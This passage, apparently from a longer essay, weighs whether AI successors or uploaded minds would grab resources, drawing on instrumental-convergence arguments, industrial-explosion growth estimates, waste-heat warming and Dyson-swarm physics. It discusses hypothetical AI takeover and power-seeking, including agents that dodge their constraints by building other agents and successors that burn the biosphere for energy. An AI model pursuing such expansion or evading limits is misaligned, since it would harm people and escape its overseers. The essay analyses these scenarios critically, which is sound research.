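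Commercial incentives also push in both directions. A company wants an AI that works hard on its customers' problems, but would presumably consider it a failure if the AI stole their money. That pressure discourages greed, but only greed the company can detect.

Tests of today's models cannot show whether successors would want more than they need. A test usually sets a small task with a clear end, where extra energy or computing power would add little to the score, so even an agent with unlimited wants might take nothing extra. Present systems also lack the technology that would make resources easy to obtain, which Bostrom treats as a condition of his argument. He warns that an agent that cooperates while cooperation serves its goals could stop as soon as its situation changes. Yudkowsky similarly argues that nobody knows what a friend who seems to have no ambitions would do with the universe,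 because he has never been offered it.

Conversely, a model that takes too much in a test may have learned to do so from similar tests, without having a lasting goal of acquiring resources. A better experiment would give a system a task it can finish, then offer it easily obtained resources afterwards and see whether it takes them. Even then, the test would involve far fewer resources than a star provides, so the result might not show what the system would do at that scale.

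### When enough is enough

An AI system could keep using resources even after reaching a goal as modest as the cup of tea. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to keep checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent prefers any positive gain to doing nothing.

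An agent that wants 32 paperclips would keep checking indefinitely that it has them only if checking has no downside it cares about, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose that each check halves the remaining doubt, and that the agent gives each check a penalty of one trillionth of the value of having its paperclips. It stops after about forty checks, having used hardly any energy. A finite goal and a slight dislike of waste would therefore keep an agent's use of resources small, unless the goal has to stay met over time. If the agent wants the paperclips to last for a billion years, it has a reason to guard them against asteroids and thieves, and no amount of protection is obviously enough.

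Another way to limit an agent is to have it satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, like Yudkowsky, object that such an agent might still build a powerful maximiser, because doing so is a reliable way to get a good enough result.

A satisficer that took the first adequate plan it found would hardly ever create a superintelligence to make tea, since putting the kettle on is easier. For a hard task, such as curing cancer, handing the work to a stronger mind might be the first adequate plan. Small risks also add up, because a satisficer makes many decisions. If each decision carried an independent one in ten thousand chance of building an uncontrolled maximiser, the chance of building at least one over ten thousand decisions would be about 63%. So the objection doesn't prove that satisficers are dangerous, but it does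 mean that a safe one must also care about what its creations do.

A dislike of change has the same weakness. Omohundro predicts that a system given a revulsion against altering its own code would get around this by building other agents to run the altered version. A successor that disliked digging up planets might likewise build another agent to do it. It would have no reason to do so if it disliked planets being dug up at all, rather than just doing the digging itself.

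The effects of impatience are less obvious. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would delay the milk, so it goes straight to the shop. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future by a fixed percentage a year would still go on expanding, because discounting shrinks both the reward from a probe launched in a hundred million years and the value of the resources used to launch it to almost nothing.

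His argument leaves out the delay between launching a probe and getting anything back. If an agent's concern for the future falls by about a tenth a year, a probe that takes a century to return anything has to return roughly 14,000 times the resources spent on it. A strongly impatient agent would not launch it, but might still use whatever was close by and quick to exploit. For a successor that started on Earth, that would include Earth, so impatience could make things worse here even while protecting the rest of the galaxy.

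Diminishing returns do not stop an agent from acquiring more resources as long as acquiring them also gets easier, which Bostrom expects of mature technology. Yudkowsky suggests that AI training would probably leave a system with a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals. Most might be modest, but if even one could always be satisfied a little better with more energy, the system would want to enclose the Sun.

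Suppose a system's utility is B + εR, where B covers all its modest goals, R is the energy it controls, and ε is a tiny positive number. If taking more energy leaves B unchanged, the system always wants more, however small ε is. But if taking some energy would lower B by δ, the system takes it only when ε times the energy gained is greater than δ. So a slight but unlimited desire for energy would be enough to make successors seek the Sun's energy, but not necessarily enough to make them destroy a biosphere they also valued. Yudkowsky claims that such a desire is likely because he thinks goals covering the whole world are simpler than goals with limits, and that training therefore tends to find them. He offers no experiment to support this.

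### What random desires would lead to

Gallow disputes an earlier step in the argument for the thesis. Bostrom argues that because resources would be useful to have, agents will probably pursue them, and Gallow says this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. Some people reply that getting resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent does not want, so people who say this are already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

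He then asks what a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would do if her desires were random. He gives each possible way the world could go its own value, drawn independently, with no outcome favoured in advance. If she is choosing between two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to choose gathering energy than sitting still.

With three or more options, some biases do appear. Gallow finds that Sia tends to avoid leaving things to chance. If one option leads to a known outcome and another to any of four equally likely outcomes, the value of the uncertain option is an average of four random numbers, which tends to land near the middle. The known outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of all the options, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia also tends to keep her present desires, and to choose what gives her more choices later. For example,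 she might have to choose between taking a prize today, which ends the game, and waiting to pick from nine others. Today's prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources, and concludes that the thesis is mostly false but contains some truth. The preference for more choices seems to reintroduce part of what he rejects, because in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model a resource is something that can make more actions available. Storing energy, for example, lets an agent put off a decision. Gallow answers that having more choices is not the same as having more power or safety. By his reasoning, Sia might prefer repeated games of Russian roulette to a safe option that ended her choices, since each round she survived would bring another decision.

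His result also depends on what "random" means. Because he draws a separate value for each complete history of the world, Sia may care as much about how she gets something as about what she gets. For example, she might prefer to keep calculating digits of pi rather than take a break to collect raw materials. Gallow points out that Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule this out by scoring only final states. But a mind with desires scattered so evenly would not be much like a system trained to cure diseases or earn money, which would care a lot about a few results and little about how it achieved them. Gallow thinks an AI trained for a task is more likely to want that task than something random, but he sets this concern aside for the sake of argument.

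He therefore undermines the claim that almost any desires would lead to resource gathering, but not the claim that certain desires would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result still applies to a successor that wants as many theorems, people or paperclips as possible and doesn't mind how it gets them.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, counts Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result among a series of attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. He describes the idea behind these attempts as the belief that many kinds of agents will find power useful and *hence* will pursue it. Gallow disputes that inference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove it by assuming that taking the resources involves no lasting loss and that the agent cares about nothing that happens along the way. Their mathematics is sound, so a critic of the theorem has to dispute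 those assumptions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) developed an abstract account of power and instrumental convergence. He concluded that the claim about power has "at least an element of truth" but might be of limited use for prediction. Gallow's paper suggests one reason: if power means the ability to get what you want, nobody can say what would give an agent power without knowing what it wants. This is less of a problem for energy, since every physical project uses some, but how much is worth collecting still depends on the agent's goals.

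### People who can copy themselves

Uploaded people would start from a human mind, rather than from random desires or habits learned from a company's training. Bostrom suggests that a faithful emulation might inherit the original person's motives, though he warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

Even if successors kept human wants, those wants could grow. An upload could have a virtual mansion using very little energy, but thinking faster takes more power, and some people would want to think faster than their neighbours. If all eight billion people were uploaded and ran a thousand times faster than a human, on hardware as energy-efficient as the brain, they would use 1.6 × 10¹⁴ W. That is about eight times humanity's present energy use, which is a lot for one planet but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

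Copying matters more. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson described a society of uploads in which an employer who needs another worker can copy the best one available for the price of hardware and power. As long as some uploads agree to be copied, and their copies will work for little more than their running costs, competition pushes wages down towards those costs. The population then grows until one more mind would earn barely enough to pay for its computer and electricity. Any extra power would support more minds, so power would stay scarce however much there was. Hanson expected such an economy to double about every month, and most of its inhabitants to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people.

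A small minority would be enough to start this. Suppose that only one upload in a million, or 8,000 out of eight billion, is willing to be copied, and that this group doubles every year while the rest of the population stays the same size. After 20 years, the group would have about as many members as the rest of the population. After 40, it could use all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, at 20 W each, if somebody built the hardware. If everyone were willing to be copied, reaching that point would take only 20 years. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, the computer scientist predicts the same kind of selection among AI systems, with physics and the supply of resources deciding which goals help their owners multiply and become dominant.

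Population growth alone would not weaken successors' attachment to Earth, since a copy of someone who loves forests loves them too. But selection could weaken it if the people who copied themselves most were those who cared least about anything except work. Most of the population would then come to share their values, even though no individual had changed. Employers might also prefer workers who did not want to spend their wages on nature reserves.

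Hanson's account depends on uploads arriving before other AI systems can do the same jobs more cheaply, whereas Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. If Yudkowsky is right, employers would have little reason to copy human minds, and uploads would multiply only if they wanted more of themselves for its own sake. A government could also limit copying, as it might limit other uses of a shared resource. It would have to enforce the limit on nearly everyone, because a single upload that escaped it could have eight billion copies in 33 years if their number doubled every year.

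## Would industry on Earth ruin the biosphere before it moved into space?

A population of uploads or AI systems can double every year only if somebody builds computers and power stations that quickly. The first would almost certainly be built on Earth, where the mines, factories, power lines and engineers already are. Nobody can yet make computer chips, or the machines that make them, anywhere else. Escaping Earth's gravity also takes at least 63 megajoules (MJ, a million joules) per kilogram, about five times the energy used to make a kilogram of steel, and rockets use several times that minimum.

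The damage to life on Earth would therefore depend on how large industry grew here before most of it was in space, and on where it got its power until then.

### How fast industry could double

Several researchers have tried to estimate how fast industry could grow once machines can build more machines without human workers, a process they call an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note.

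In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems watch them through phone cameras and tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double the average worker's output, that better-run firms would triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to ten. The estimate seems generous, because making ten times as much steel would take more ore, furnaces and electricity as well as better steelworkers.

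In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Each year, US factories produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, which suggests that a fully automated industry could copy itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think this would fall to a year or less if AI directed the work. They calculate that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but they raise this to about a year because new factories are slow and costly to build.

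Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Forethought expects, based on other industries, that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third one, the first nine doublings would take a little over five years and the tenth would take about six weeks.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at a very small scale. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for such machinery. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources. The analogy with animals is loose, though,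 because rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a self-copying factory has to mine and refine its own materials and supply its own power.

The yearly figure has the best support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated it from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.) Combined with data on the equipment each industry holds, these tables give the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there are not enough workers to staff extra factories, a limit that robots would remove.

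Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives a central growth rate of 0.79 a year, which doubles output in about ten and a half months. Output still doubles in just over two years when he assumes that robots and computing cost ten times as much and that factories run no harder than today. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months after adjusting production for speed, for example by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

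Industrial growth would not start at full speed, because today's economy makes few robots and provides many services, such as haircuts. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

### What might slow it down

Oil is the only material Binder expects to run short, since cheap reserves would be gone by the time the economy had grown severalfold. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would wreck the climate. An economy run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, he finds that growth would barely slow even if worsening ores meant that mines needed two or three times as much equipment per tonne of copper or nickel, because mining is only about 1% of output.

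Energy payback time is a tighter limit. A power system that takes a year to produce the energy used to build it cannot double much faster than once a year, and today's solar panels take about that long. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* therefore describes a panel made of plastic film with a few thin layers of light-absorbing material, designed to last one year instead of twenty-five. Together with the cables, towers and iron-air batteries needed to carry its power 1,000 kilometres and store it overnight, it would produce the energy used to build it in about ten days. Binder estimates that the system could double in roughly two weeks once the factories and the delays in supplying them are included.

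This shows that energy alone need not rule out doubling every few weeks, but not that a whole economy could grow that fast. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year, and Binder thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, could be slower to copy than power stations. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* thought chips might hold back growth by about the fourth doubling. Binder replied that they were too small a share of total equipment to matter much, though he admitted he had not studied them in detail.

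Economists tend to raise a more general version of this worry. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" would limit explosive growth, because when production needs many tasks done together, the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before there were no more workers to move. This assumes the freed workers could do the remaining task. If it needed years of training or a scarce machine, growth would stall earlier.

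Regulation could also slow the build-out, but Binder doubts that it would stop construction, because factories could be built almost anywhere and a country that refused them would soon fall behind one that did not. When Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, they discussed yearly doubling as a result that holds even under heavy regulation. A reader who shared the interview liked Binder's work but objected that it shows such explosive growth is possible and gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair. Binder's calculation is persuasive if full automation is assumed, but nobody has fully automated an economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve economic indicators month by month, finds no decisive evidence of a takeoff so far.

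### Working out the heat

The heat that industry would add to the Earth can be calculated without settling how fast it grows. Balbi and Lingam start with a planet at a steady temperature, which must lose heat as fast as it gains it. Sunlight delivers S = 1,360 W per square metre to a disc facing the Sun. A sphere has four times the area of that disc, so the average over the planet is S/4. Earth reflects a share A, about 0.3, and absorbs the rest. The ground radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, and a fraction τ of that, which depends on the atmosphere, counts as escaping. If industry releases Q watts per square metre, then

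S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Without industry, Q is zero and the temperature has its natural value, T₀. Dividing the equation with industry by the equation without it removes τ and σ:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S)

Taking the fourth root and subtracting 1 gives the warming, ΔT, as a fraction of T₀:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Earth absorbs about 238 W of sunlight per square metre and has an average temperature of about 288 K, or 15 °C. Human energy use, spread over the whole planet, comes to about 0.04 W per square metre, which warms Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The table shows what happens as energy use doubles, assuming all of it ends up as new heat.

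| Doublings from today | Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (W per square metre) | Warming (K) | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 times | 2.6 | 0.8 | 420 |
| 8 | 256 times | 10 | 3.0 | 560 |
| 9 | 512 times | 20 | 6.0 | 630 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 41 | 11.7 | 700 |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 164 | 40 | 840 |

Balbi and Lingam treat 6 K of warming as the first danger threshold, because ecological simulations suggest that rapid warming of that size could collapse biodiversity worldwide. At around 12 K, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At around 42 K, the planet could start losing its water, which would end life as we know it. They use these thresholds to derive their limit of about 1,000 years at 1% annual growth in energy use. If energy use doubled every year instead, warming would reach 6 K nine years from now.

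The formula is crude, and Balbi and Lingam expect it to understate the eventual warming. It holds the planet's reflectivity fixed, so it leaves out the effects of melting ice and changing clouds, as well as the heat trapped by the extra water vapour in warmer air. When they applied it to the waste heat that climate modellers had projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, they got 0.36 K of warming, compared with the modellers' 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap may be wider for larger changes. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 W per square metre, for which the formula gives 1.2 K of warming, while climate scientists' central estimate is about 3 K.

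However, the formula gives the planet's eventual temperature, and the sea takes time to warm. Heating its top 100 metres by 1 K takes about 1.4 × 10²³ J. An industry that doubled every year from today's level would release about seven times that in ten years, so the water would lag well behind the 11.7 K in the table. If it doubled every two weeks, the same ten doublings would take 20 weeks and release only enough heat to warm that layer by a quarter of a degree. Land stores much less heat and would warm sooner. Even so, an industry that grew very fast could finish growing on Earth, or leave, before the oceans warmed much.

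Carbon dioxide would probably do serious damage before waste heat did. Balbi and Lingam put the present heating from human greenhouse gases at 2.7 W per square metre, almost 70 times that from waste heat, which would have to double six times to match it. A successor that wanted to grow quickly would also have a reason to burn coal and gas. According to the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, an economy using today's fuels could double in about seven months, while one running on today's solar panels would need about seventeen.

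### Panels or reactors

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel anyway. The panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

Qₛ = P × (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

where P is the solar power absorbed and Aₛ is the share of light that the panel reflects. For a perfectly black panel, Qₛ is 0.3P, so the panel heats the planet less than a third as much as a reactor releasing the same power.

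That comparison favours the panel, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that the panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful energy. A panel that turns a quarter of it into electricity adds about 1.2 J of heat for each joule it delivers. A nuclear power station adds about 3 J, because it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, and a fusion plant that drove turbines would add only slightly less. Panels therefore still add less heat, but by a smaller margin. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects existing flows of heat, but that overlooks how panels change the amount of sunlight reflected.

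How much solar panels warm the planet also depends on the ground they cover. Bright desert reflects about a third of the light that reaches it, while dense forest reflects only about a tenth. Panels over a forest would therefore hardly warm the planet, though they would kill the forest.

Plants need the light that panels absorb. Many solar farms leave gaps between the rows where grass grows, but the gaps waste sunlight that an indifferent successor could use. The thin panel described in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* leaves no gaps. It rolls out over the ground like the plastic sheeting that farmers use to suppress weeds, and steel staples hold it down, so almost nothing would grow under it.

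At a sunny site, that panel would deliver an average of about 40 W per square metre. Matching present human energy use would take about 500,000 square kilometres of panels, which is close to Kleidon's figure. They would easily fit on the desert, rock and other barren ground that makes up about a fifth of the world's land. Panels would fill that ground between the fifth and sixth doublings of energy use. After a little more than eight doublings, they would cover all land on Earth and supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ W.

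The power source therefore determines how the damage would happen. Reactors producing 6 × 10¹⁵ W of electricity would leave the land free, but they would release about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ W of heat, enough by the formula to warm the planet by about 10 K. Panels would add considerably less heat, but they would cover the land and leave no plants on it. Life in the sea, where algae do about half of the world's photosynthesis, might survive if the panels covered only land.

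A shortage of materials could stop the panels from spreading that far. The panels, cables and batteries would need about 880 million tonnes of copper for every 10¹⁵ W, and known resources are about 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for a little over a quarter of the land. Designers could stretch the copper by using aluminium wiring, which is bulkier but would work for most purposes.

### Is a forest worth burning?

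In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares used an unchecked figure of ten days' sunlight per square metre to argue that an AI could treat living things as fuel.

The usual source for the amount of living matter is a 2018 census by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, who estimated it at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants, nearly all on land, hold about 450 billion tonnes of that. At Kleidon's 40,000 J per gram of carbon, the plants contain 1.8 × 10²² J, or about 120 MJ per square metre of the world's land. A sunny site receives about 17 MJ per square metre in a day, so the plants on an average square metre of land hold about a week's worth of sunlight. Soares's figure is a little high for the average and too low for dense forest.

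All living things together hold about 2.2 × 10²² J, which is small on the scale of the whole planet. It equals the sunlight that Earth intercepts in about 35 hours, or about 35 years of present human energy use. Human bodies hold about 60 million tonnes of carbon and would power present industry for a day and a half.

Forests pass Soares's test because they yield far more energy than it takes to collect them. A tonne of fresh wood, half of it water, holds about 10,000 MJ, and a lorry uses about 0.8 MJ to carry a tonne one kilometre, so the lorry could carry the wood some 12,000 kilometres before using as much energy as the wood contained. Most sea life probably fails the test because it is spread too thinly. It holds about 6 billion tonnes of carbon, or less than 1 MJ of energy beneath each square metre of the sea's surface. Filtering the top 100 metres of water beneath that square metre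 would take about 1 MJ, even at very low pressure.

Soares is right that an indifferent successor could gain from burning the forests, but it would gain more from the land they stand on. The panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* would take about five weeks to deliver as much energy as the plants they replaced, and would then go on delivering it. Burning the plants for electricity might help with the switch, since it would supply roughly enough energy to make the panels, cables and batteries for the same ground. Anyone who wanted fuel would also find at least thirteen times as much carbon in coal, oil and gas as in all living things, and coal is already dry and lies in thick seams.

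### Cooling the Earth or leaving it

A successor that wanted to keep growing without overheating the planet could try to cool it, most directly by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and shades in space. Offsetting the waste heat of eight doublings would mean blocking about 4% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. After ten doublings it would be 17%, and after twelve almost 70%. By the thirteenth, industry would release more heat than the Sun supplies, and blocking all the light would no longer be enough. Plants would be in the dark before then, unless the shade let through only the colours they use.

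Moving industry into orbit would keep the heat it generates there off the Earth, but launching it releases heat. Zhu and Zhu note that a vacuum is a good insulator, so a large data centre in orbit could cool itself only by radiating, with fins spanning several square kilometres. They add that it would have to run long enough to keep more heat off the Earth than its launch released. By a rough calculation, that would take about six months if a rocket burns 400 MJ for each kilogram it puts in orbit and each kilogram of equipment then uses 25 W.

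A six-month wait is short for an industry that doubles every year or two, but far too long for one that doubles every two weeks, which would double thirteen times in the meantime. An industry growing that fast could not solve its heat problem by launching finished equipment. It would need to launch a small set of machines that could build the rest from lunar or asteroid material.

The cost of moving industry into space depends on future launch prices and on how much of an industrial economy can work without supplies from Earth, and nobody can yet estimate either with much confidence. But cooling gets harder with every doubling, because each adds as much heat as all the earlier growth combined, while sending machines into space should get cheaper as industry expands. A successor that cared about living things would probably do better to leave by the eighth or ninth doubling, and earlier if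 its power came from solar panels spreading over farmland and forest.

A successor indifferent to life could keep expanding on Earth for longer, because machines can stand more heat than animals. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists boiling the oceans and dismantling the biosphere for energy among the ways that industrial expansion would kill people by default. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, the average surface temperature would reach 100 °C after thirteen or fourteen doublings, and probably sooner, since evaporating oceans would trap more heat. Ignoring life would therefore gain the successor at most four or five doublings on Earth beyond the 6 K line. That is about four or five years if industry doubles every year, or about two months if it doubles every two weeks. The two-month figure is close to Christiano's guess that keeping Earth livable would delay a successor by nearer a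 month than a year.

A successor that had started building in space early would face a shorter delay. If a tenth of its industry were already there when growth on Earth stopped, that part would need a little over three doublings to reach the size of the original total. If only a thousandth were there, it would need about ten.

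## What would collecting the Sun's light and mining the planets do to Earth?

Moving industry into space would keep its heat away from Earth only while the industry used a small share of the Sun's output. A swarm of collectors that captured a large share of the Sun's light would change the radiation that reaches Earth. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, explains that the swarm could not store much of this energy, because the Sun's output would soon heat the collectors until they fell apart. They must therefore give off as much energy as they take in, mostly as infrared radiation. The effect on Earth depends on whether the collectors lie inside its orbit or outside it.

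The sums are easiest for a complete, thin, black shell. Nobody could build a rigid one. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, calculated that a solid shell ten metres thick would have to be about a billion times stiffer than the strongest known material. But a dense swarm would radiate in much the same way. The shell can lose heat only from its outer face, because whatever the inner face radiates lands on another part of the shell. If its radius is R, its temperature is T and the Sun's output is L, then

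L = 4πR²σT⁴, so T = (L/4πR²σ)^(1/4)

At Earth's distance, the shell would receive 1,361 W of sunlight per square metre (L/4πR²) and have a temperature of 394 K (121 °C). Temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of distance, so a shell 2.13 times as far out would be at 394/√2.13 = 270 K (−3 °C).

### Collectors between Earth and the Sun

Successors with limited material would probably build inside Earth's orbit, since compact swarms do the most per kilogram of hardware.

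A complete shell around the Sun at Mercury's distance would reach about 630 K and radiate the Sun's whole output evenly in all directions. Earth would still receive 1,361 W per square metre, but as infrared, with less than a ten-billionth as visible light. The sky would be darker than on a moonless night, and photosynthesis would stop.

Infrared from the swarm would keep Earth from freezing solid, though the average temperature might fall from today's 15 °C to near 5 °C. A black ball at Earth's distance from the Sun settles at 5 °C (278 K), whether sunlight or infrared warms it. Earth is warmer than that today because its atmosphere lets sunlight in but holds heat back, which more than makes up for the 30% of sunlight that Earth reflects. Both the reflection and the atmosphere's warming effect would weaken under infrared, since clouds and oceans absorb most of it and the air would stop much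 of it on the way down. Soares warns that whatever the AI had not burned would freeze, but that would happen only if the swarm sent its heat elsewhere, for example by aiming it away from the planets. Even if Earth didn't freeze, most living things would die for lack of light.

A real swarm would let some sunlight through because, as Wright notes, collectors on random orbits would often shade one another. If their total area equalled that of the sphere they occupied, they would catch 63% of the light, leaving Earth with 37% of its daylight. With three times that area, they would catch 95%, leaving Earth with 5%.

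The dimming would also come late and fast. A swarm that keeps doubling in size would go through dozens of doublings before it blocked 1% of the sunlight, and nobody on Earth would notice any change during that time. About seven more doublings would then block nearly all of it.

### A shell beyond Earth's orbit

A shell outside Earth's orbit leaves the daylight alone, but it traps heat. Its inner face radiates as much as its outer face, and that radiation fills the space inside evenly, so every square metre of Earth receives an extra σT⁴. For a black ball in Earth's place, the new temperature follows from adding the two sources of heat:

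T_Earth⁴ = 278⁴ + T_shell⁴

| Distance of the shell from the Sun | Shell temperature (K) | Extra heat on each square metre of Earth (W) | Warming (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just beyond Earth's orbit | 394 | 1,361 | 138 |
| Twice Earth's distance (Dyson's choice) | 278 | 340 | 53 |
| 2.13 times Earth's distance | 270 | 300 | 48 |
| Jupiter's distance | 173 | 50 | 10 |
| Saturn's distance | 128 | 15 | 3 |

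These figures leave out the atmosphere, which would probably increase the warming. Dyson's sphere would have killed almost everything on Earth, even without blocking any of the sunlight that reaches it. To keep the warming to about 3 K, a complete shell would have to be nearly as far from the Sun as Saturn, where it would need 90 times as much material as one at Earth's distance. By Wright's formula, it would do only about three times as much computing, so successors who did not care about Earth would have little reason to build that far out.

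*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) reaches a similar result for a sphere made of solar cells by balancing the energy the cells absorb against the energy they give off. Solar cells lose efficiency as they get hotter. A sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would be at about 400 K and could turn at most 25% of the light into electricity. Closer to the Sun, it would either get too hot to work well or interfere too much with Earth's sunlight. It would work better farther out, but a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. That is close to the 138 K in the top row of the table.

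Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22% of a full sphere there. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into 1.56 × 10²⁵ W of electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. The warming seems to be this low because Peters joins the cells to a black outer surface that sheds their heat, presumably mostly away from Earth. If each panel radiated equally from both faces, the same simple energy balance would give a warming of 5 to 7 K.

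Press reports of Peters's findings conflict. Universe Today's headline says Earth would become uninhabitable, while pv magazine reports that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life. Peters writes in his summary that such a sphere could allow life to persist, but that Earth would need a system to control its temperature. He told pv magazine that the project is "absurd and comical" at today's scale, and that he also meant it as a comment on climate change.

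### A hole is not enough

In the posts that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky described sparing Earth as leaving a hole in the shell of collectors around the Sun. The successors would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight, which is Earth's share. Whether they would choose to do so is a separate question, but leaving the hole is a harder engineering problem than it sounds.

Each point on Earth's day side receives light from the Sun's whole disc. At Mercury's distance, the bundle of rays that will reach Earth is about 860,000 kilometres across, so the hole in the shell must be that wide. It would take up about one part in 73,000 of the shell, or 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. Most of the light passing through the hole would miss Earth, and collectors farther out could catch it. So his figure is a fair minimum, but reaching it takes a second set of collectors.

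The gap that lets sunlight through to Earth would also have to move with Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance would orbit the Sun every 88 days, crossing the plane of Earth's orbit twice each time, so no strip of the sphere could stay empty. Each collector would have to turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. Broken collectors could not turn, so keeping Earth lit would require constant maintenance.

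Very light collectors could avoid this problem. Wright calculated that the outward push of sunlight roughly cancels the Sun's gravity on a sheet weighing 0.8 grams per square metre. A slightly heavier sheet would feel only a weak net pull, so at Mercury's distance it could take a year to orbit the Sun. It would then keep pace with Earth, and the hole could stay lined up with Earth.

Heat is a bigger problem. The hole would let through Earth's normal 1,361 W per square metre of sunlight, while the rest of the swarm sent it another 1,361 W of infrared. A black ball receiving both would be 53 K hotter than one receiving sunlight alone. Without other precautions, a swarm with a hole in it would therefore kill nearly everything on Earth with heat.

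The collectors could avoid this by aiming their radiators away from the plane in which the planets orbit. Otherwise, Earth would need a shade that let through light from the Sun's disc but reflected the infrared from the swarm around it. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, mentions a shield of many satellites flying in formation near the balance point between Earth and the Sun, 1.5 million kilometres away. A ring-shaped shade there would need to be about 1.3 million kilometres across to block a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. At ten grams per square metre, it would weigh about as much as an asteroid 20 kilometres wide, a tiny fraction of the mass of even the lightest swarm.

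If a swarm blocked a tenth of the sunlight reaching Earth, mirrors near the planet could restore it. They would need a combined area of about 14 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Antarctica, and could weigh as little as 140 million tonnes. Earth would also need a shade to protect it from the swarm's infrared radiation.

Shades do not help much inside a complete black shell, because the heat comes from every direction. Even in total darkness, Earth would settle at the shell's temperature. The shell itself would have to change, and Wright's account of how radiation bounces around inside one suggests how. If the inner face absorbs a share e of the infrared that reaches it, a share t escapes through gaps and the rest is reflected, the heat inside falls to e/(e + t) of what a closed shell would produce. With no gaps, the fraction is 1 however reflective the inner face is. With gaps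 over 5% of the surface and an inner face that absorbs only 5% of infrared, the heat falls by half. The shell would therefore need both gaps and a reflective inner face.

Ellery also cites a proposal to cool Earth by moving it farther from the Sun. A large asteroid would repeatedly carry orbital energy from Jupiter to Earth. Moving Earth to 1.5 times its present distance would take about a million passes, one every 6,000 years. The whole process would take about six billion years, far too long to protect people from the effects of a swarm.

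### How much matter a swarm needs

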